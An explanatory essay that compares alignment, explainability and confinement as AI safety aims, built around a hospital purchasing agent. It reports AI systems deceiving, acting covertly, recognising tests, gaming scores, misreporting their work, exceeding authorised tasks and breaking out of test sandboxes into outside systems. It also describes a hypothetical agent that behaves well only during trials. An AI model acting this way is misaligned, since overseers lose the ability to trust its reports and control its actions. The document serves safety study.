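# How alignment, explainability and confinement trade off as goals for artificial intelligence

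## What the three aims are and how they differ

Alignment concerns what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is trying to do, explainability concerns why it did what it did, and confinement concerns what it is able to do. Alignment is the degree to which the system pursues the goals intended by its human principals, the people it acts for. Explainability is how far an overseer can learn why the system decided as it did. An overseer is the person or body responsible for checking a system and able to stop it. Confinement, which many sources call containment, covers limits, enforced from outside the system, on what it can access, say or affect.

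Most of the systems now under discussion are built on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. A model learns to do this through training, which adjusts a very large collection of numbers inside it until its output scores better against some measure. The first measure is how well the model predicts the next piece of existing documents. Later stages use human judgement. *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), describes a common version in which people compare alternative answers from the model, a second model learns from those comparisons how to score answers, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high scores. Nobody writes down the model's goals or reasons at any point, so an engineer can't open the model and read the rule that produced an answer, as they could with a payment from an ordinary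 payroll program.

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions through other software, with little or no human approval of each step. Suppose a hospital uses one to order drugs. The agent reads the stock records and the operating schedule, forecasts what the wards will need, and places orders with suppliers. The chief pharmacist oversees it. The agent is aligned to the extent that its orders serve what the hospital wants, which is roughly the right drugs on the shelf, in date, at a fair price. It is explainable to the extent that the pharmacist can find out why it placed a particular order, such as forty boxes of a blood thinner. A spending limit of, say, $20,000 a day and a list of approved suppliers confine it, because the payment software rejects any order that breaches either one, whatever the reason for it. The limit and the list together make up the agent's permission set, the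 range of actions open to it.

A program's "goal" is shorthand for the result its choices tend to bring about across many different situations, and the word need not imply anything about an inner life. A faithful explanation names what really produced a decision. A language model can also produce a fluent paragraph of reasons on request, but that paragraph may have little to do with what produced the order. The pharmacist can get a faithful explanation in several ways. She can read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. She can change one input at a time, for instance by raising the recorded stock of blood thinner in a test copy and watching whether the order shrinks. Or she can ask engineers to examine the model's structure and internal activity, the part of explainability called interpretability.

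The aims also attach to different things. Alignment is a relation between a system's goals and somebody's intentions. Explainability depends partly on the reader, since a pharmacist may not understand a record that an engineer can follow. Confinement depends on the system's surroundings. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson treated it as a constraint that others can impose on a program when it runs, not as an intrinsic property of the program. If a second hospital installs a copy of the purchasing agent and forgets the payment check, the copy has the same goals as the original but no spending limit.

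### One aim without the others

The three aims concern different things, so a system can achieve any one of them without the others. Suppose the purchasing agent has exactly the hospital's goals, but nobody can read its workings. It correctly orders three times the usual quantity of an antibiotic because the ward records contain early signs of an outbreak. The pharmacist sees only the quantity, so she can't tell whether it reflects a good forecast or an error, and the hospital has no way of knowing that the agent is aligned. She must either approve the order on trust or cancel it and risk running out of the drug.

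An agent can have bad goals and still keep accurate records. Suppose a contractor has trained the hospital's purchasing agent to maximise the rebates that suppliers pay, and its log accurately records that it chose the more expensive brand because the rebate was larger. Explaining the choice doesn't change the agent's goal, so it protects the hospital only if somebody reads the log, sees the problem and has the authority to stop the purchase.

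An agent can be harmless without being aligned or explainable. For example, a hospital's purchasing agent might pursue the lowest unit price regardless of expiry dates and give no account of its choices. If it can buy only gauze and gloves, from two suppliers, for up to $200 a day, the hospital can lose at most $200 a day. Confinement makes this agent harmless, but it has two limits. Small losses add up, and $200 wasted every day comes to $73,000 in a year if nobody notices. A spending cap also doesn't prevent harm from inaction. An agent responsible for ordering insulin could order none and stay within its cap, and patients would suffer. The gauze buyer is harmless partly because its job is one where doing nothing does little harm.

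An agent can pursue what the hospital intends and still misread a stock record. That is a failure of competence rather than of goals, a distinction discussed below because some definitions of alignment erase it. The payment software rejects a $50,000 order whether a bad goal, a forged invoice or an honest mistake caused it.

### Where the ideas came from

All three concerns appear together in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article that the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in *Science* in 1960. Wiener argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations and so be both effective and dangerous. His evidence, modest by present standards, was that machines that learned checkers could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play, using tactics that person had not foreseen. He worried that people may in principle be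 able to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has finished the task, when it is too late. Human control works by feedback, and an operator who lacks information does not know when to turn the machine off. Wiener compared the operator's position to ataxia, a condition in which the patient's muscles work but he cannot stand, because he gets no signal of where his limbs are.

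Later writers remember the article for a remark that follows from that worry. Wiener writes that if people use a machine they cannot interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast for them to have the data in time, then they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Quotations often shorten the condition, but the condition connects the three aims. Wiener asks for certainty about purpose when people cannot intervene, and on his account they cannot intervene because they understand too late. Read this way, the remark already implies that people need a correct purpose more when they have less explainability and confinement. His example is a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. The owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

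Lampson wrote about confinement thirteen years later, in the context of computer security rather than AI. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, such as a commercial service, on his own confidential data. Even if the program can access only what it should, it can harm the customer in two ways: it may not perform as advertised, or it may leak the data to its owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad performance short of certifying the program, though he noted that bad performance at least leaves evidence in its wrong outputs. Leaks leave no such evidence, and he called preventing them the confinement problem. The split resembles the one between alignment and confinement, except that the hospital may not recognise a wrong output, since an order for a needlessly expensive brand looks much like any other order. Lampson also aimed to confine an *arbitrary* program.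 Such a guarantee requires no information about what the program is for or how it works, which accounts for much of the later appeal of confinement.

Programs that explain their own conclusions are about as old as Lampson's note. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections, could show which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Trained networks have no such rules to show, so this kind of explanation was lost as they spread. Explainable AI became a research field of its own in the 2010s, amid public concern about racial and other bias in software for criminal sentencing and credit decisions. DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense, ran a programme under that name to produce models that users could follow without a great loss of performance. Such work can reveal when a system reaches right answers on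 worthless grounds. In a case from 2017, an image-recognition system had learned to detect horses by looking for a copyright tag that happened to accompany pictures of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the methods differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which concerns AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, compares the familiar problem of getting an employee to carry out a sponsor's wishes with the newer problem of getting an AI to carry out its developer's. Bostrom argued that developers cannot solve the newer problem by watching how the system behaves, which leaves two classes of method. Capability control restricts what the AI can do, and motivation selection restricts what it wants to do. A summary of his argument published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains that either method would have to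 be in place before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards the system might have a decisive advantage over the people trying to control it.

Motivation selection corresponds closely to alignment. Capability control is broader than confinement. The entry on it at the EA Forum, a discussion site, lists four kinds: boxing, which cuts a system's channels to the outside world; incentive methods, which arrange its surroundings to reward good behaviour; stunting, which weakens the system or limits its information; and tripwires, which shut it down at signs of danger. Boxing is confinement in the ordinary sense. Stunting changes the system itself, and incentive methods work only if the designers know something about the system's goals. Explanation has no class of its own in this scheme because it restricts neither a system's abilities nor its goals. Tripwires come closest to explanation,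 because someone must decide which signs to look for.

### How authors group the aims

Later authors have not settled on Bostrom's division or on any other. Ji and Qiu's survey defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, though it notes that no definition is universally accepted. It names four principles that an aligned system should satisfy: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Interpretability requires that people can understand the system's reasoning and that the reasoning is truthful, and controllability requires that people can direct the system and intervene when they need to. Much of what the pharmacist might ask for, including a readable log and a working stop button, therefore counts as alignment in this scheme. The survey defines alignment this broadly because a dishonest system can pass a test of its behaviour,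 so evidence of alignment has to come from more than behaviour. It counts gathering that evidence as half of the work of alignment.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists monitoring, alignment and security measures as three separate safeguards that reinforce one another. They are not fully separate, because OpenAI defines alignment as making systems behave as intended and "responsive to human oversight", and the second half of that definition is close to what Ji and his co-authors call controllability. Monitoring is also narrower than explainability. A monitor could flag the rebate-seeking agent's order as unusual without showing the pharmacist what produced it.

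A broad concept of alignment is convenient for a survey that maps a research field, but it obscures whether pursuing one aim hinders another. If a system counts as aligned only when people can understand it, then an agent with the right goals and unreadable workings is by definition not fully aligned. Then whether training for better goals makes a system harder to read becomes a question about two parts of alignment rather than two separate aims. Ji and colleagues allow some separation, since they describe their four principles as intermediate objectives that serve alignment, not as ends in themselves. Still, trade-offs are easiest to state when alignment refers to goals alone.

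### Aligned with whom, and with what

Even alignment in the narrow sense raises the question of whose goals count, and at what level. Ji and colleagues point out that the "human" in "human intentions" can mean one person or all of humanity. An intention can be a literal instruction, the wish behind it, or a preference that shows only in what people do. If the pharmacist types "order the usual saline" on the day the usual supplier announces a recall, following her literal instruction would result in a different order from the one she wants.

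*Position*, a paper by Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) at a major machine-learning conference, gives the fullest treatment of the ambiguity in the word "alignment". They argue that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what is to be aligned and with what. They find three common pairs of answers in the technical literature.

| Name | What researchers try to align | What they try to align it with |
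|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that they can measure in a given task | The developers' intentions |
| Social Judiciousness | Systems in use, together with their social setting | An external standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover Avoidance | The goals of future, highly capable systems | Goals that do not lead to an AI seizing control |

Their standard example of the gap between the first two rows is a recommender system, the software that chooses what a social media user sees next. It can maximise clicks, just as its designers want, while feeding addiction or political polarisation. The hospital agent can fail in the same way. Suppose it detects an approaching shortage of a cancer drug and buys six months' supply. This is what the hospital intended, and its patients benefit. But if the agents of several large hospitals do the same, the small hospitals in the region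 run out. The agent could explain all this faithfully, buy only from suppliers on the approved list, and stay within its spending limit every day. An agent can therefore satisfy all three aims in their narrow senses and still harm people outside the hospital. That harm will be caught only if someone has already decided to include those people's interests in the agent's goals or limits.

Task Reliability also differs from the definition of alignment by goals. Under Task Reliability, a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible, so the agent that misreads a stock record is misaligned even if its goals are faultless. Jha and colleagues show why it can be a mistake to conflate the two definitions. Someone concerned with misinformation will count work that makes language models state fewer falsehoods as progress in alignment. Someone concerned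 with takeover may disagree, because the same work makes the models more competent, and they fear a more competent system with bad goals.

Jha and colleagues anticipate the objection that such conflicts are rare and that the ideals mostly support one another. They grant that some techniques, such as filtering training data, serve several ideals at once. But they answer that anyone who claims broad harmony needs to give a positive argument for it, and they have not found one in the published literature. That seems fair, though their own case is conceptual. They show that the ideals can conflict and leave it to experiments to measure how often they do in practice. The European Union's AI Act illustrates the practical stakes. They observe that it refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between the ideals. An auditor under the Act therefore has little principled basis for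 choosing between a test for demographic bias and a test for whether a system can copy itself.

Alignment can also mean a problem that people solve or fail to solve, rather than a property of a system. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith writes about superintelligent agents, meaning agents vastly better than human experts at nearly every cognitive task. He says that to solve the problem, people must build such agents, avoid losing control of them, and become able to use their main abilities safely. If people build the agents and keep control, but can use them only for a few tasks or in extremely restrictive environments, they have "handled" the problem but not solved it. On his account, confinement alone can therefore provide safety, but it gives up most of the agents' usefulness. He also allows that a system may be safe enough without having exactly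 the right motives in every respect.

### Four positions and four disputes

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about which aim to rely on most. Some favor alignment, arguing that a system with the right goals needs little monitoring and few restrictions. Others put explainability first, arguing that overseers who cannot see why a system acts cannot tell whether it has good goals or only imitates them well. Advocates of confinement reply that limits work even when nobody knows what a system is pursuing, as is usually the case with trained models. Still others think developers should combine all three because each fails under different conditions.

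The choice depends on four disputed questions. The first is whether training a system to behave well makes it harder to understand, as might happen if training rewarded the purchasing agent for records that please the pharmacist. The second is whether explanations weaken confinement, since an agent that can explain itself to its overseer can use those explanations to influence her. The third is how much confinement reduces a system's usefulness and what people can learn about its goals. An agent that can never spend more than $200, for example, gives the hospital no evidence of how it would spend $20,000. The fourth, which Wiener's conditional sentence already raised, is whether the aims are substitutes, so that progress on one makes the others less valuable, or complements, so that it makes them more valuable.

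## The case for relying on aligned goals

A goal still applies in situations that the author of a rule did not foresee. Suppose a flood closes the road to the hospital's main drug supplier. An agent that only follows a reorder schedule sends its usual order there, and the payment software approves it because the supplier is on the approved list and the total is under the cap. An agent that aims to keep the right drugs on the shelf tries another approved supplier, or alerts the pharmacist if none can deliver. People who favour relying on alignment regard such surprises as a normal part of useful work. If the hospital could list every situation in advance, it could write an ordinary program instead of using an agent.

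Supervision has a similar difficulty. If the agent places 500 orders a day and the pharmacist has time to check ten, the other 490 go unchecked, but the agent's goals affect all 500. Goals also matter when a limit fails. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented the incidents, but also that the models should behave appropriately when other defences fail. In one incident the model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real. That may have been luck, since the model usually carried on when researchers re-ran the episode.

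Alignment is also the only one of the three aims that gives a system a reason to help. If an agent doesn't order the insulin a hospital needs, neither a cap nor a faithful record of its reasons will make it do so. An agent with the hospital's goals would have a reason to order the insulin, and might also tell the pharmacist, unasked, that two wards are recording the same drug under different names.

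Bostrom called capability control at best a temporary and auxiliary measure. He expected it to weaken as systems grew more capable, so anyone who did not plan to keep a superintelligence confined forever would have to get its motives right. Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls the non-adversarial principle, that developers should never build a system that is trying to harm them and then count on stopping it. In his view, if a safety measure has to defeat the system it guards, the developers have already made a mistake. Yudkowsky does not believe that present training methods can produce the right goals, so he opposes building superintelligence for now.

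The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more hopeful. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people give it. He would instead have the machine aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as its ultimate source of information about them. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it does anything drastic. Russell and his colleagues used a model called the off-switch game to argue that it also has a reason to let people switch it off. On this version of the view, an aligned system accepts some outside control because of its goals.

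### How developers instil goals

The most common way to shape a language model's goals is the training outlined earlier, in which people compare its answers. Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train language models to follow instructions.

The developers first collect raters' comparisons of the model's outputs. For example, the model might write two drafts of a drug order for a week of heart operations. Only draft A includes a reserve of blood thinner, and the rater picks it.

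A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score, written r. The developers assume that the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If A and B have equal scores, the probability that the rater prefers A is 0.5. If A scores 2 points more than B, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. With a gap of 4 points, it is about 0.98. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. If the reward model scored A 2 points higher but the rater chose B, the model had assigned that choice a probability of only about 0.12, so training would narrow the gap.

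The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change the result. A high score therefore means that raters would probably prefer an answer to the alternatives, which may all be bad.

In the last step, the developers use reinforcement learning. The first model answers many new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher scores more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers resembling those that people compared. Without such a check, the model may learn to earn high scores without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. For example, if raters tend to prefer orders with long justifications, the purchasing agent may learn to write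 long justifications.

Despite this weakness, the method has a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

Raters who compare answers don't write down the standard they apply. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the standard down. Their model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle, and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices replace many of the human comparisons described above. A hospital might write, "Prefer the cheaper of two equivalent drugs unless a change of brand would put patients at risk." The pharmacist can read that sentence and object to it, which she can't easily do with 50,000 comparisons.

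*Deliberative Alignment*, by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), goes further and trains a model to reason about the principles before it acts. The developers give a model a specification, a document that describes how it should behave, and collect its reasoning and answers on difficult requests. Another model, which also has the specification, grades the results. The developers then remove the specification from the requests and train the model on the best examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the specification without being shown it. They follow this with reinforcement learning. They hope that a model that has learned to reason from a principle will apply it in situations its training examples did not cover. Because this method also trains the reasoning text, it may affect how far an overseer can rely on that text as evidence.

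### Evidence that training works

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined that hope with OpenAI in September 2025. Their study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen and colleagues, concerns scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Scheming is hard to observe directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on a specification that forbids covert action and deception, then tested them in more than 180 environments that differed greatly from the training tasks. The rate of covert action fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

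The remaining 0.4% would matter to a busy hospital, where an agent that places 500 orders a day would act covertly twice a day at that rate. The study's situations were designed to elicit misbehaviour, though, so covert action would presumably be less frequent in ordinary purchasing. The models also often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments that varied this awareness showed that it lowered the rate of covert action. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the test.

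Alignment also has to keep pace with capability, which depends on how quickly researchers can find methods that work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic released in August 2026, used AI agents to search for such methods. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available models. The ten included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and tried again.

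The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model from 0.40 to 0.85 on a test with a maximum of 1 would score 75%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each problem so that a method with no gain on one of them scored zero overall. They also kept one test hidden from the agents and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

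The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They beat the untrained model on the hidden test in all ten cases and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the proposals of six experienced researchers. That comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods after each result and the researchers could not. The agents' figures also come from the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 20% is an average over the human proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%.

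The improvement may also have reduced usefulness. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues could not distinguish these falls from chance, but their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it rules out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

Another experiment in the study bears more directly on whether developers can align systems stronger than the ones they already trust. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 brought that version to 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, using about 2,400 examples. The released model scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise its score on that same audit, though the result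 is still striking for so little data. The researchers did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), but none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. They warn that an agent more intent on its score could behave worse.

### Evidence from released and unreleased models

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published with the model on 22 September, reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on the company's main alignment test, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It also says the model is much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the boundaries it has been given. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which records the model's testing before release, judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment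 to be low.

That judgement is less favourable than the one Anthropic used to make. Three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had changed its assessment from "very low" to "low" because the security-test incidents had made it less certain. Its confidence fell even as measured behaviour improved. The Opus 5.5 card also reports that when Anthropic tested it as an agent without its usual additional safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

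The "low" rating reflects more than the models' goals. It rests on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which combines claims about goals, such as that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, with claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably mitigate the harm if a model did have bad goals. Outside scrutiny of that argument has been limited so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing.

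OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra was less encouraging. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October but shelved it in late September. In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in anything to do with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

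Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes one such trade-off. The new model was less prone to stop before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", but it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Similarly, an agent that gives up whenever a supplier is out of stock is of little use to a hospital, but one that opens an account with an unapproved supplier has exceeded its authority.

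Advocates of alignment can point out that tests found the fault before release and that OpenAI thought it serious enough to withhold a more capable product. But the episode also shows that a developer with great resources can train a newer model that behaves worse. OpenAI still has to find out what caused the regression.

### Good behaviour and good goals

All of this evidence concerns behaviour, and Bostrom himself explained why behaviour may be weak evidence of a system's goals. In his "treacherous turn", a system with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and starts pursuing those goals once they can no longer stop it. Until then, its record looks the same as an aligned system's. If the hospital's rebate-seeking agent could tell a trial month from live operation, it could buy the cheaper brand throughout the trial and switch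 to the one with the larger rebate afterwards.

Developers already face part of this problem. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks they may do so more consistently than researchers currently believe. This makes the usual statistics of testing less reliable. If the purchasing agent handled 1,000 trial orders without a fault, the pharmacist could normally be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.3%. But that inference assumes the trial orders resemble live ones in every way that affects the agent's choices. If the agent can recognise a trial, running another 10,000 trial orders will not make that inference valid.

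Tests can give misleading results even when a model conceals nothing. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in the four security incidents, yet its audits before release had not detected misalignment that severe. It had never tested a situation with the same combination of features as those incidents.

One reply is that developers can learn from such failures. Anthropic simulated the circumstances of the most serious incident, and Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In a test kept out of training, Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, a tendency to read evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. These comparisons suggest that training can change a disposition as well as individual answers. But 30% is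 still high, and Anthropic cautions that simulation results may not carry over to real systems.

Defenders can also say that the objection is about how people know a system's goals, not about whether good goals are valuable. That is right, and it is a good answer to anyone who would give up on alignment, but it doesn't help the pharmacist much. She has to decide how much to trust the agent before she has seen it act in an emergency, and more evidence from its behaviour may not be enough to decide. If behaviour can't distinguish an aligned agent from a good imitation, she needs some way to find out why the agent acts as it does.

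### Whether there is an agreed target

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, object to the goal of aligning AI with human values. They argue that this goal cannot be well defined, because people disagree widely about morality both within and between societies. Reconciling people's ethical systems would, in their view, take decades if not centuries, and AI may advance much faster. They also doubt that human values would suit advanced AI even if everyone agreed on them. Human morality reflects the fact that people live only once, whereas an AI could be copied or rebooted with little or no loss. Finally, they expect an improving system to become better at escaping any values people impose on it.

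Kornai and colleagues would base safety on reasoning, since they expect a system's rationality to grow as it develops. They start from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts purposefully and reasons consistently must accept that they should respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Gewirth held that denying this principle is self-contradictory. Other researchers have since formalised his argument so that a computer can check it. Kornai and colleagues propose to use a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to develop systems that combine learned components with a theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions. The prover would be the only tool such a system could use.

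The proposal depends on alignment more than its title suggests. A computer can confirm that Gewirth's conclusion follows from his premises, but this does not show that the premises are true. More importantly, a system might prove the principle and still not act on it. Kornai and colleagues recognise this difficulty, connect it with David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, and leave open which part of their system should control the other. Whoever makes the system act on the principle will have given it a goal, so they will still have an alignment problem, with Gewirth's principle as the target. The principle also leaves practical questions unsettled, such as whether the hospital's agent should buy six months' supply of a scarce cancer drug when patients at other hospitals have the same right to well-being.

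The objection is strongest against systems meant to act for humanity as a whole. In 2004 Yudkowsky tried to answer it for such systems with "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The AI would act where those idealised wishes agree, so nobody would have to settle what is moral beforehand. But nobody knows how to compute such wishes or how much they would agree. A purchasing agent requires much less agreement about values. The hospital can tell it to keep drugs in stock, stay within its authority and report truthfully what it has bought, and people with very different moral views can accept all three instructions. The failures that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra broke basic requirements like these, and people could recognise them without agreeing on a theory of ethics.

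Some disagreement remains even in a narrow job, and preference learning can hide it. Suppose 60% of raters would buy a generic drug and 40% would pay more for the established brand. By the formula given earlier, the generic scores about 0.4 points higher. An agent trained only to maximise the score would then buy the generic every time, and its orders would not show that 40% of raters preferred the brand. A written principle doesn't remove that disagreement, but it lets the hospital's staff see which option the agent will choose and debate it before the agent starts buying.

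## The case for relying on explanation

A pharmacist who knows why an AI agent ordered forty boxes of blood thinner can act on the reason. If the cause is a mistyped stock count, she can correct the count, which will also improve later orders. If the agent expects a busy week of operations but she knows two surgeons are on leave, she can challenge the forecast. If the reason is a supplier's rebate, she can refuse the order and ask who trained the agent.

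People who put explanation first also argue that alignment and confinement depend on it. Good behaviour alone can't confirm that a system is aligned, as Bostrom's treacherous turn illustrates, and it can't show whether a limit is set correctly either. If the agent reaches its $20,000 cap three days in a row, the hospital can't tell whether to raise the cap or repair the forecast until it knows what the agent was trying to buy and why.

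Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the broadest version of this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), which traces many of the risks of AI to its opacity. Developers cannot see what produces a model's behaviour, so they struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Amodei wants a check, like a medical scan, that has a high probability of finding faults such as a tendency to deceive and that developers could repeat after each round of training. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He expected a dependable scan for very advanced AI to be five to ten years away, and he worried that such AI would arrive sooner.

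Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, call internal transparency a basic requirement for aligned systems. They propose that developers build models from separable parts and keep permanent records, so that an outside auditor could trace an output to the part that produced it. Insurers and buyers could then demand those records. They admit that these constraints reduce raw capacity somewhat and that current tools don't scale to the largest models.

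An unfaithful explanation would give the pharmacist none of these benefits, and might leave her worse off than no explanation would. The main kinds of explanation differ a good deal in how faithful they are.

### Models simple enough to read

One way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model that a person can read in full. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should try this first when a decision can seriously harm someone. She uses "black box" to mean a model that outsiders can't follow, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret.

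One of Rudin's examples is a scorecard that predicts whether a person leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It has five yes-or-no items, each worth one point or minus one, and a row that converts the total into a risk. A hospital could use the same format to predict whether a drug will run out before the next delivery. The hospital items here are invented, but the conversion is from Rudin's scorecard.

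| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Stock covers less than seven days' use | +1 |
| Stock covers less than three days' use | +1 |
| The supplier delivered late in the past month | +1 |
| The operating schedule is busier than usual | +1 |
| An equivalent drug is in stock | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of running out | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

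These percentages come from the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(total − 1)), which is the same curve that reward models use to turn a difference in scores into a preference.

Suppose the hospital has five days' stock of blood thinner, a supplier that was recently late, a busy schedule ahead and an equivalent drug on the shelf. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, which means a 73% risk. An agent set to reorder above 60% would place the order. But the pharmacist knows that a flood delayed the last delivery and that the road has reopened. She subtracts the point for the late delivery, the risk falls to 50%, and she postpones the order. Rudin strongly emphasizes this ability to combine a score with facts from outside the database. With an opaque score, the pharmacist would not know how much to subtract for the flood, or whether the late delivery had affected the score at all.

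A scorecard like this can still be the product of machine learning. Rudin and her colleagues wrote software that searches for the whole-number points that best fit past cases, with a penalty for every item used. For models made of if-then rules, the software minimises

(share of past cases that the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The search is hard for a computer, and it takes more expertise than training an ordinary black box.

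A readable model shows how it reached its total, but not what causes shortages. Late deliveries and shortages might occur together only because both are common in winter. The pharmacist would see that the agent counts late deliveries, but she would need other evidence to know whether a more punctual supplier would prevent shortages.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many developers assume that a model people can read will predict less well. Rudin calls this a myth, at least as a general rule. Her best-known counterexample involves COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with three rules that an algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23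 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On the Broward County data, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of each kind of error.

Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%.

The COMPAS example is weaker evidence about complexity than it first appears because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy did not improve accuracy. Her other cases bear more directly on complexity. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team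 find faults in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well as black boxes, and one from Rudin's group won a prize.

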